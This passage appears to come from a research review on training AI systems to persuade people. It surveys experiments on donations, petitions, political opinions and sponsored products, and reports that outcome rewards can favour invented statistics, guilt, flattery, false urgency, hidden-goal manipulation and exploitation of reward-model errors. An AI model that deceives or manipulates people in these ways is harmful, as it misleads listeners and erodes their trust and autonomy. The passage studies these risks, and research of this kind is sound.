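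The difference can change which tactic training favors. Suppose the school-meals system gives its honest reply to 100 people, and 50 agree and give a dollar while the other 50 refuse. The total reward is 50 × 0.6 = 30. Now suppose it asks 100 similar people, "You wouldn't let these children go hungry, would you?" All of them agree out of embarrassment, but only 40 give a dollar. The total reward is 40 × 0.6 + 60 × 0.2 = 36. Training would favor the embarrassing question, even though it raised $40 instead of $50. A reward based on the donation alone would have favored the honest reply.

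These values are illustrative, because the signals in the actual system may have a different range. A broken promise still scores higher than a refusal as long as agreement and change of mind use the same scale, because agreement has twice the weight.

The trained policy may not have learned this preference, because the system never observes the three signals directly. Three small reward models predict them from the text, and they do so poorly. The donation model explains about 15% of the variation in its target, the change-of-mind model about 6%, and the agreement model about 1.5%, which Zeng and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. The agreement term, which has a weight of 0.4, is therefore close to noise. The policy may have learned to exploit errors in the predictions instead of eliciting broken promises.

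### Results with a simulated listener

Zeng and colleagues trained their policies on 1,000 simulated conversations and collected 240 more to test each version. Versions with the personality estimate generally accumulated more predicted reward than those without it. Versions with the change-of-mind penalty had fewer predicted changes of mind and slightly higher predicted donations. The researchers plotted these results as curves and didn't quantify the differences.

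The donations in these tests are a reward model's predictions, based on conversations with another model. No people took part or gave money. Since training also used predicted rewards, a higher score could mean that the policy is more persuasive or only that it better exploits the predictor's mistakes. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on predicted rewards without human feedback, and that errors in the predictors may carry over into the policy.

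Another problem is that the simulated listener can slip into the persuader's role. In the paper's sample conversation, the persuader asks how much the listener would like to donate. The listener replies, "Would $2.0 feel comfortable for you today?", and adds that this could feed five children for a month. The strategy label beside this answer still says that the listener has provided a donation amount, and the persuader replies that this is great. One sample can't show how often this happens, but a listener that starts raising money itself is very easy to persuade.

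Zeng and colleagues did not measure manipulation either. They state that the system avoids manipulative persuasion because it infers personality from the conversation and not from fixed stereotypes. That might make the personality estimate fairer, but a policy that learns which listeners give in to praise could still use an accurate estimate to exploit them. In the sample conversation, the persuader says it is a relief that people like the listener still care, and the listener agrees to donate in the next message.

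### The limits of borrowed replies

The policy in this system chooses a tactic but doesn't write the reply. A search program looks through the human persuaders' replies in PersuasionForGood for one that uses the chosen tactic. It scores each candidate as

0.8 × similarity to the conversation − 0.2 × similarity to replies already considered,

and takes the highest. Neither term involves money. Training can thus make praise more frequent, but it can't turn a mild compliment into a more effective and less honest one.

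This protects listeners to some extent. The system is unlikely to produce the false ten-minute deadline unless a human persuader once used something similar, and the human persuaders hardly ever used threats or urgency. But because the policy had almost no opportunity to try threats or invented deadlines, their absence from this system's conversations would be very weak evidence of whether a donation reward encourages them.

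The protection also has two gaps. First, when no human reply is similar enough to the conversation, a language model writes one, and nothing restricts that reply to what human persuaders said. Second, a borrowed sentence can become false when a program uses it, as with "I donated this morning," which may have been true of the worker who typed it in 2018.

The two planners restrict wording less, because a language model writes every reply. Yu and colleagues' search can pick the most effective of a few versions, but ChatGPT's weights stay the same, so a lie that works in one conversation doesn't become more likely in the next. Training does change part of the system built by He and colleagues, but it uses replies already in the transcripts, so it can only reinforce what a human persuader or ChatGPT wrote. A donation reward could build up new forms of deception only if the model wrote its own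 replies and learned from how well each one worked.

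## Training a system to change opinions

The donation systems learned from old transcripts or from another model's predictions of whether a listener would donate. Researchers working on political opinions have trained systems on the recorded reactions of real people, then tested those systems on more people.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three unusually large experiments in which 19 language models tried to persuade British adults on 707 political issues. The experiments had 42,357 individual participants, or 76,977 when people who took part more than once are counted each time.

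Each person rated how much they agreed with statements about one issue on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with a model for two to ten turns, and rated the same statements again. Most people in the control group instead chatted with a model about something harmless, such as cats or dogs.

On average, a conversation moved opinions by about 9 percentage points relative to the control group. Talking with GPT-4o moved them about 3 points more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, which suggests that people had not just been agreeing to be polite.

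### Choosing the best of twelve replies

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. They trained it to predict the persuasive outcome of each conversation after every turn, using only what had been said so far.

The persuader wrote 12 candidate replies at each turn in the second experiment and 20 in the third. The reward model scored them, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect, a method called *best-of-n selection*. Like Yu and colleagues' search, this method leaves the persuader's weights unchanged.

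Selection can still change a model's behavior a great deal. Suppose a model arguing that a city should close its center to cars can write three kinds of reply. The probabilities and scores here are invented.

| Reply | Chance that the model writes it | Reward model's score | Chance of being sent, best of 12 | Chance of being sent, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General argument | 89% | 5 | 25% | 10% |
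| Accurate statistic | 10% | 7 | 64% | 72% |
| Invented statistic | 1% | 8 | 11% | 18% |

The program sends the invented statistic whenever at least one of the candidates contains it. With 12 candidates, the chance of this is

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%.

In a seven-turn conversation, the chance that the listener receives at least one invented statistic rises from 7% to 57%. The reward model gives invented statistics a slightly higher score, which is enough to cause this increase without anyone teaching the model to invent them.

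With *n* candidates, selection can make a rare reply at most *n* times as common, and it can never send a reply that the model wouldn't write. A developer can restore the original behavior by removing the reward model. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so it isn't bound by these limits, and removing the reward model after training doesn't restore the original behavior.

### What selection and imitation achieved

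The researchers tried selection on two groups of models. The "open" models were two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 405 billion weights, and the researchers had trained these for ordinary conversation themselves. The "developer-trained" models were GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which OpenAI and xAI had trained by methods they do not fully disclose.

They also trained the open models by imitation. They predicted each person's final rating from the first rating, the issue and the person's background, then kept the quarter of conversations in which the real rating most exceeded the prediction. After removing conversations with weaker models, they trained the Llama models to copy about 9,000 of these apparent successes.

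The table shows the change each method caused. Accuracy is the share of the persuader's factual claims that a fact-checking model rated above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Opinion change (pp) | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection, open models | +2.32 | +1.15 | −2.22 |
| Imitation, open models | +0.26 (not significant) | +0.42 | +4.89 |
| Selection, developer-trained models, second experiment | −0.08 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) | −1.20 (not significant) |
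| Selection, developer-trained models, third experiment | +0.80 | +0.32 (not significant) | −0.30 (not significant) |

Across the two experiments combined, selection made the developer-trained models about 0.63 points more persuasive. The smallest model, Llama with 8 billion weights, gained the most. It rose 51%, from 5.9 points to 9.0, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so limiting access to the largest models would do little to stop someone from building a system this persuasive.

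Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the developer-trained models gained less because their replies to a given prompt are more alike. If all 12 candidates make nearly the same argument, it hardly matters which one the program sends. They also think their procedure understates what a reward model could do, because all the candidates at each turn followed the same instruction. If the candidates included both a story and a list of statistics, the choice between them could matter more.

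Imitation probably failed because the ratings were noisy, so many of the "successful" conversations were presumably lucky. The reward model had the advantage of learning from failures too. Imitation did make the Llama models more accurate, perhaps because many of the copied conversations came from GPT-4o, whose claims were already more accurate than theirs.

Personalization also did little. The researchers gave the persuader or the reward model the listener's initial rating and reasons, and in some versions their age, party and other details. This added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no version added more than one point. The result concerns political opinions and may not carry over to donations.

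### More claims, fewer of them true

The researchers randomly gave the persuading model one of eight instructions. The simplest was to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or get the listener talking before arguing. The most effective was to supply facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the simplest instruction.

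This instruction also made the models less accurate. The table compares it with the average of the other seven in the third experiment.

| Model | Opinion change (pp), others → facts | Claims per conversation, others → facts | Accurate claims, others → facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.5 → 10.4 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.8 → 15.4 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% |
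| Grok-3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% |

The rise in the number of inaccurate claims is a bigger problem for the listener than the fall in the percentage that were accurate. The March version of GPT-4o went from roughly two inaccurate claims per conversation to more than ten, because it made three times as many claims and a larger share of them were wrong. These conversations lasted about nine minutes, and few people could check ten claims in that time.

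Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive a system would be if it combined the most effective model, instruction and training. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. In these conversations, opinions actually moved by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. The conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions.

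They conclude that the methods that increased persuasiveness "systematically decreased factual accuracy". In their data, instructing models to use facts lowered accuracy, and so did selection with the open models, though selection lowered it by only about 2 points. But in the third experiment, selection made the developer-trained models more persuasive without a detectable loss of accuracy. Among open models that had received the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

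The biggest drop in accuracy was between two versions of GPT-4o, a change the researchers had no part in. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI's training presumably caused the difference, but nobody outside the company knows which part of the training was responsible or whether it was meant to affect persuasion.

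GPT-4o extracted the claims behind the accuracy figures, and a version of GPT-4o with web search rated them. The ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on 198 messages (a correlation of 0.84), but all 198 came from the August version of GPT-4o, so the agreement for Grok-3 or the March version is unknown. The ratings also measure only whether a claim is true, so they don't distinguish fabrications from other errors, such as repeating an outdated unemployment figure.

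### Do the claims cause the persuasion?

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned models, training methods, instructions and personalization, so comparisons between those groups show cause and effect. For example, selection made the Llama models more persuasive and less accurate. The researchers did not randomly assign the number or accuracy of claims in a conversation, so the evidence that claims are what persuades people is weaker.

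That evidence is mainly a correlation across the eight instructions. Instructions that produced more claims also produced more opinion change, by about 0.30 points per claim. The correlation is 0.77, but its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the relationship could be anywhere from very weak to nearly perfect. An instruction to use facts also changes more than the number of claims. It may make the replies more specific, more confident or more relevant.

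A rough calculation suggests that the number of claims explains little of what selection achieved. Selection added 1.15 claims to the open models' conversations. At 0.30 points per claim, that comes to

1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35 points,

out of a gain of 2.32. The researchers also asked people how much they felt they had learned, and the same calculation with those answers gives about 1.3 points. That is much more, but someone who has just changed her mind may say she learned a lot for that very reason. Grok-3 is another awkward case, since it made the most claims of the four models in the third experiment and was less persuasive than two of them.

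To test whether false claims persuade better than true ones, Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information and compared it with the same model given the usual instruction to use facts. The version told to fabricate was 0.73 points less persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. They take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a byproduct of persuasion rather than its cause.

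It is weak evidence, because the instruction to fabricate lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points, so we would expect the two versions to be about equally persuasive whether or not lies work. The researchers also found that conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once they accounted for the total number of claims. But the least accurate models in the first experiment were also the smallest and least capable, which would hide any advantage of lying.

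If inaccuracy is only a byproduct, developers should be able to check claims before sending them without making the system much less persuasive. But if false claims help persuade people, an honest system will be less persuasive than a dishonest one, and developers will be under pressure to accept the lies.

### A smaller experiment with different results

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite pattern in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. Imitation helped in their experiment, and training on measured opinion change had no detectable effect.

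They started from a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write more persuasively, so they first trained it on web pages promoting conspiracy theories, which made it comply. They then added two stages:

1. *Supervised training.* The model learned to reproduce persuasive arguments from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. These were pairs of a claim and an argument for it.
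2. *Preference optimization.* The same dataset records how far each argument moved its readers' ratings. The researchers paired arguments for the same claim whose effects differed by more than 2 points, and trained the model to favor the more effective one.

The method they used for the second stage, Identity Preference Optimization, minimizes

(h − 1/(2τ))²,

where h is how much training has raised the log-probability of the better argument relative to the worse one. The constant τ sets the target for h. Training widens the gap until it reaches 1/(2τ) and then stops pushing, which keeps the model from drifting without limit toward the winning arguments.

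The researchers randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts from the model after one of its three training stages, texts from GPT-4, or neutral texts. Each person read texts on ten political issues, spending at least 45 seconds on each issue. All of the models' texts were personalized.

On the researchers' scale, the average change was 0.103 for the conspiracy-trained model, 0.178 after supervised training and 0.185 after preference optimization. Supervised training had an effect of d = 0.30, or 0.30 times the typical spread between people, and preference optimization added d = 0.03.

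The second figure leaves open whether preference optimization helps. With about 175 people in each group, its margin of error is roughly 0.21 either way, so the true gain could be anything from slightly negative to nearly as large as the gain from supervised training. Dalmiere and colleagues note that they have not shown the two versions to be equivalent. They also suggest that the system may have learned most of what it could from the dataset during the supervised stage, since both stages drew on the same arguments.

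The first figure compares the supervised model with a model fresh from training on conspiracy websites, and the experiment had no group that read texts from the original Llama. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model relearning how to write a decent argument. In the larger study, the Llama models were already competent at conversation before imitation training began, so they had less to gain from it.

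The two studies differ in several other ways:

| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Dalmiere and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people received | A conversation | A text to read |
| How outcomes were used | To select among replies | To change the model's weights |
| Source of the outcomes | 56,283 new conversations | An existing dataset, already used for the supervised stage |
| Factual accuracy | Measured | Not measured |
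| Preregistered | Yes | No |

Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister their study, meaning that they did not publicly record their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. They call this an oversight and say that they fixed their plan in advance. Readers cannot verify this, but the result for supervised training (p = 0.006) would remain significant after correcting for the three hypotheses they tested.

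More strangely, GPT-4's personalized texts in the smaller study had no more effect than the neutral ones, whereas a single message from GPT-4o moved opinions by about 6 points in the larger study. Dalmiere and colleagues liken their neutral text to "a standard informative text", so it may have moved opinions by itself. Because this result is unexplained, the smaller study is a poor basis for ranking training methods. The evidence for selection with a reward model is much stronger.

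### Training against a simulated listener

Neither study trained a persuader on listeners' reactions to its own replies. Research from 2025 and 2026 does this with simulated listeners. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) takes its framework from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory about how a persuader can influence a rational listener by choosing what evidence she sees.

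The theory shows how far someone can get without lying. Suppose a listener will support the car ban if she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that it would help local shops, and she currently puts the chance at 30%. The persuader can commission a study and decide how strict it will be. A perfectly accurate study would win her over 30% of the time. The persuader instead picks a lenient one, which always reports a benefit when there is one and also reports a benefit in three sevenths of the cases where there is none. The chance of a favorable report is now

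0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

After a favorable report, the listener's estimate is 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%, which is just enough for her to support the ban. The persuader has doubled the success rate, even though the listener knows exactly how lenient the study is and nobody has told her anything false. The ban won't help the shops in half the cases where she supports it.

Her average belief, however, is still 30%, because she ends at 50% six times in ten and at 0% the other four. A stance-change reward would therefore average zero, while a reward for winning her support would double. The choice of reward thus affects whether training favors this kind of selective evidence.

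Cheng and You report that reinforcement learning made even small models more persuasive in their simulations. These gains depend on how the simulated listener reacts. Bozdag and colleagues also trained persuaders on simulated opinion change, and their paper's title, *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*, suggests a problem with simulated listeners. If a listener readily gives up a correct answer, training will reinforce whatever made it do so, including false claims that a person would have questioned.

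## Which tactics move people

Training on outcomes reinforces whatever works on the listener. The best evidence about which tactics work comes from experiments in which researchers told commercial language models to persuade people, often with a specified tactic, but did not train them on donations or signatures. The results therefore suggest which tactics an outcome reward would favor, but they don't show what a trained system would do.

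### Eight ways to ask for a signature

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each person in the persuasion groups talked for about seven minutes with a model that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. The researchers told the models not to reveal this aim. To sign, people had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

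The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second experiment used newer models, different instructions and some different petitions, so the cause of the larger effect is unclear.

The second experiment also randomly assigned one of eight tactics to each persuasive conversation. This avoids the main problem with PersuasionForGood, where persuaders chose their tactics in response to the listener.

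| Tactic | What the model was to do | Rise in signing (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Planning | Settle when, where and how the person will act | 21.2 |
| Escalating commitment | Move from shared values to a stated intention to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images and injustice | 16.2 to 20.6 |
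| Identity labeling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they will feel if they do nothing | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Impact information | Explain what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Issue information | Give facts and expert findings about the issue | 16.2 |

For four of the tactics, the table gives the range implied by their rank. The eight groups were about the same size and averaged 19.7 points, so these four must have averaged about 19.

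All eight tactics worked, and most of the differences between them are too small to interpret. With about 1,000 people per tactic, the gap between any two has a margin of error of up to about 4 points. The combined approach clearly beat issue information, but its lead over planning could easily be due to chance.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

Issue information was the least effective tactic for getting signatures, although it was among the best at changing opinions in the same study and had been the most effective instruction for changing political opinions in the 2025 experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how much they supported the petition before and after the conversation, and found no correlation between a condition's effect on support and its effect on signing. The correlation coefficient was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first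 experiment, and 0.18 across the eight tactics in the second.

These correlations don't rule out a moderate or even strong relationship. With only eight tactics, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Random error in the estimated effects also pulls correlations toward zero.

The results for information are more convincing because they are consistent across both experiments. In the first, issue information raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200. It raised signing no more than the random instructions did (12 points against 13). Conditions in which people said they had learned more also changed opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations between reported learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16.

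One possible explanation is that the two effects occurred in different people. In exploratory analyses, opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already supported it. Supporters may sign simply because someone asks them, without the new facts that an opponent may need.

Rewarding stance change and rewarding donations may teach a system different tactics. Suppose a woman already rates free school meals at 95 out of 100. A system trained on stance change can gain at most 5 points from her, so its training does little to teach it how to get her to donate. It gets more reward for presenting facts that move people who disagree. A system trained on donations can gain a full dollar from her, perhaps with the question, "Would you like to give the dollar now, on the next page?"

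The two systems might also learn different manipulative tactics. The system trained to change opinions could take the obvious shortcut of inventing statistics. The system trained on donations might learn to extract a series of small promises from people until they are embarrassed to refuse. But the eight-tactic comparison measured signatures, so the tactics may rank differently when people are asked for money.

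The small differences between tactics also matter for training. If about half the listeners sign, a researcher would need roughly 700 conversations with each tactic to reliably detect the 7.5-point gap between the best and the worst. Detecting the 0.6-point gap between planning and escalating commitment would take more than 100,000 conversations with each. Training can change a model's behavior without statistically significant differences, but when two tactics are this close, chance and the starting model's existing tendencies could largely determine which one becomes common.

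### Raising money for Save the Children

The strongest evidence on donations comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The paper first appeared in June 2026, and a later revision added a follow-up survey. In one of its four experiments, people chatted by text with either the model Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, without being told which. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

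The canvassers came from AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour, and the best performers could win prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers told Claude to use impact information, meaning concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude raised the average donation from the £1 bonus by 21.3p, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p.

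Claude's lead over the canvassers seems to have come more from larger gifts than from more donors. The share of people who gave was 6 percentage points higher with Claude, and the average gift among donors was 12.9 pence higher. A reward based only on whether someone gave would therefore miss much of the difference.

The comparison probably understates how persuasive the canvassers are in their usual work, where they raise money by talking to people. Here they had to type every message and couldn't paste in prepared text. The donations also came from a small bonus that people had just earned, which they may have given away more readily than money they already had.

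Claude was instructed to explain what a donation achieves, with arguments like "a dollar pays for four school meals," so a fundraising system can be effective without instructions to pressure anyone. But the experiment tested only one set of instructions, so it can't show that such arguments raise more money than guilt or a false deadline.

The researchers also asked people how strongly they had experienced seven persuasive mechanisms, matching the seven single tactics in the petition experiment. Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all seven. Its biggest lead was on planning, at 15 points on a 100-point scale. Its lead on impact information was 10 points, even though the instructions had called for that tactic. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people who feel convinced may rate every mechanism highly, so these scores are a poor guide to what Claude did.

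Other experiments find that models can raise donations. White, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, had 1,952 people divide $1 between their favorite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation. A personalized conversation with a model increased the foundation's share by 46.6%, and a fixed message written by a model increased it by 28.7%. These are relative increases, so they are not comparable with the 21.3 points for Save the Children. Because the conversation was both interactive and personalized, it is unclear how much each feature contributed.

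### Many claims, and few noticed lies

The other three experiments in the Save the Children paper measured opinions on British policy issues. They suggest why models were better than people at changing minds, even when the people were elite debaters, including four world champions.

The models averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and their 4.1-point lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

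Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of factual claims explained 89% of the variation in opinion change, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that persuasion depends on the number of claims, whether or not they are accurate.

The evidence for this is good but incomplete. The experiment randomly assigned the limit on length and speed, so the limit did cause the drop in persuasion. But as in the 2025 experiments, the number of claims was not randomly assigned, and a shorter message also has less room to explain an argument or answer an objection.

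The coached debaters provide a rough check on the claims explanation. They made 54% more claims after coaching. In the comparison between limited and unlimited models, each doubling of claims was associated with about 2.6 points of additional opinion change. If the same relationship held for the debaters, they should have gained about 1.6 points. They gained 1.0, with a margin of error of 1.5, which is consistent with the claims explanation but also with no gain.

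People hardly noticed false claims, which is the most worrying result. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. This suggests that listeners rarely notice a lie in time for it to lower a reward based on the conversation's outcome.

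In the 2025 experiments, telling a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment by Timm and colleagues in which a model invented plausible statistics during personalized debates and changed more opinions than standard human arguments did. But the model's arguments also differed from the human ones in authorship and personalization, so the result doesn't show that lies persuade better than the truth. The likelier danger is that false claims work about as well as true ones, in which case an outcome reward gives a system no reason to check its facts.

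The analysis of claims covered opinions but not the Save the Children conversations, so it is unclear whether the number of claims also explains the donations, or how many of the figures Claude gave donors were correct.

### How long the effects last

In September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations, the researchers surveyed the same people again. The models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The follow-up was not preregistered, but it covered an unusually long period. The small effect that remained suggests that people had not merely been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

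People in the Save the Children experiment received another £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation decision. The charity still has the first gift, so a fading effect matters less to a fundraiser than to a campaign that needs people to hold an opinion until an election.

If the developer measures the outcome minutes after the conversation, a tactic that changes someone's mind for an afternoon gets the same reward as one that changes it for years.

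### Emotional pressure

Two of the eight petition tactics relied on feelings. Emotional activation aroused empathy and outrage, while anticipated regret involved asking people to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing, which can come close to a guilt trip. Each raised signing by at most about 4 points more than issue information did. Even that difference doesn't measure pressure, since an honest description of a hungry child also arouses empathy.

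In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested manipulation more directly, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One group talked with a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and fear. A second group talked with a version that had the same kind of hidden goal but no instructions to use those tactics, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent information. A third group read one-sided information cards.

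In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of replies from the first version and 8.8% from the second contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, but the results for listeners were almost identical.

| Public policy outcome | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became much surer of a view they already leaned toward | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
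| Gave part of their bonus to a campaign group | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.1% |

People learned only afterwards that the campaign groups were fictitious. The 0.1-point difference in giving has a margin of error of about 3 points, so manipulation is unlikely to have increased giving by a large amount here, though a small increase is possible.

Manipulation appeared to help in some of the other conversations. In those about investment, 49% of people told by the manipulative version to favor a fund they already preferred became much more committed to it, compared with 42% for the version with only a hidden goal. In those about health supplements, the manipulative version changed which product people preferred in 55% of the cases where it tried to, compared with 41% for the hidden-goal version. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations, so it is unknown which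 tactics produced these gains. The hidden-goal version was also told not to deceive, which may have made it less persuasive.

In the policy conversations, guilt and fear were linked to less success, while telling people to distrust those around them or blaming an outside group was linked to more belief change. These are correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of tests. A model may use guilt because the listener is already resisting, as persuaders in PersuasionForGood probably did. Guilt in that dataset was still associated with 40% lower odds of a donation after Petrova and colleagues adjusted for the listener's mood and interest, but no such adjustment captures everything a persuader can infer from a reply.

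The tactic labels may also be wrong, because a language model assigned them. It was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set chosen to include borderline cases. Many borderline cases involve guilt, since "some children here go without lunch" may be either a fact or a reproach.

These experiments therefore give no evidence that emotional pressure raises more money. But none of them randomly assigned guilt alone, so it is too early to assume that an outcome reward will discourage its use.

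### False urgency

The evidence is weakest for the false ten-minute deadline. None of the experiments described here compares an invented deadline with the same request made honestly. Akbulut and colleagues included false urgency and scarcity among their eight manipulative tactics, but they discuss only the effects of other tactics. Human persuaders in PersuasionForGood used urgency too rarely to show whether it works.

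The planning tactic is the most similar to a deadline. It raised signing by 21.2 points by getting people to decide when and how they would act. A deadline may work partly in the same way, by stopping people from putting the decision off. If so, the school-meals system could get some of the benefit honestly by asking, "Would you like to do it now, before you close this page?" It is not known whether a false deadline would add anything.

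The experiment to find out would not need to be very large. If the honest reply persuaded 50% of people to give a dollar and the false deadline persuaded 60%, about 400 people per version would usually be enough to detect the difference. The researchers would have to deceive the people shown the false deadline and tell them the truth afterwards, as the DeepMind team did with its fictitious charities. A third version with a real deadline would separate the effect of urgency from that of the lie.

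### Flattery

Identity labeling is the petition tactic closest to flattery. The model encouraged people to think of themselves as someone who turns values into action, and signing rose by 16.2 to 20.6 points. The praise puts pressure on people to sign, because someone who accepts the description may feel inconsistent if they then refuse. The result doesn't show what effect a plain compliment, such as "You sound like a generous person," would have.

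Personalized praise could also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) finds that appeals written by language models can raise more for charity than human-written ones, but warns that personalization may backfire when it doesn't fit the recipient. This could happen if a system misreads one sentence and compliments someone on her love of children.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured the effect of praising a product in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalog in which a random fifth of the books were designated as sponsored. When a chatbot only listed the sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one. When the researchers told it to persuade people to choose them, 61.2% did.

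The chatbot described nearly all the sponsored books in superlatives, but the gap between its praise for sponsored books and its praise for other books didn't predict whether the customer chose a sponsored one. This may be because it praised the sponsored books in almost every conversation, which left too little variation to detect an effect.

The tactics that best predicted success played down the alternatives. The chatbot attached warnings and reservations to other books, or gave them short, flat descriptions. Adapting the pitch to the customer was a weaker predictor. The chatbot rarely made outright false claims.

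The chatbot chose these tactics during the conversation, so they may partly reflect which customers were easier to persuade. Still, an audit that looks only for flattery and lies could miss them. "This one is rather slow in the middle" may be true, and it is manipulative only when the chatbot omits the same warning about an equally slow sponsored book.

### Can persuasive facts leave people better informed?

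One defense of persuasive systems is that much of their power seems to come from information. A woman who hears 37 relevant facts about a policy may understand it better, even if the system's aim was to change her mind. Hackenburg and colleagues accept this possibility and add that human political campaigning is often selective or misleading too.

The benefit depends on whether the information is more accurate than what she would otherwise have heard. In their experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. A mostly accurate model may be an improvement on a misleading leaflet, but perhaps not on a careful news report.

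The listener also has to be able to absorb the facts. The opinion conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and a rapid series of claims can leave them unable to tell which ones matter. Even at 90% accuracy, three or four of 37 claims would be false, and the listener would probably not notice.

Even an accurate system could mislead people if every fact it gave supported the same side. Someone who hears ten true arguments for closing the city center to cars and none against it knows more than before, but she may be further from a sound judgment. Listeners can do little about inaccuracy or imbalance during the conversation, so preventing them is mostly up to the people who build and deploy the system.

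## How outcome-only training increases fabrication and coercion

The persuaders in the experiments on tactics were following instructions. Wei and colleagues instead trained persuaders on outcomes, then examined how their tactics had changed.

### The Old Bailey game

The setting comes from *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Cheng and colleagues took transcripts of trials held from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and split each trial into separate items of evidence, such as one statement by one witness. Wei and colleagues used 1,121 of these trials for training and kept 100 for testing.

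The persuader, a Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters, plays the prosecutor and sees the full list of evidence. It sends the juror three messages of about 500 words each. The juror, a larger model called Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, sees the charge and the prosecutor's messages but not the list, and there is no defense lawyer.

The juror is either neutral, starting at a 50% probability of guilt, or stubborn, starting at 10% with instructions to demand overwhelming, corroborated evidence and to discount mere rhetoric.

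Two other instructions affect how much can be concluded from the results. The prosecutor's prompt includes "Be honest about what you present." The juror is told that the prosecutor may withhold evidence, but that any evidence it reveals "is always true". Nothing in the game enforces the prosecutor's honesty, and the juror has no reason to doubt an invented witness.

The reward is the rise in the juror's belief over the three messages, plus 0.1 times a score for correct format. A prosecutor that moves the stubborn juror from 0.1 to 0.9 earns 0.8 before the format bonus. Training lasted 100 steps.

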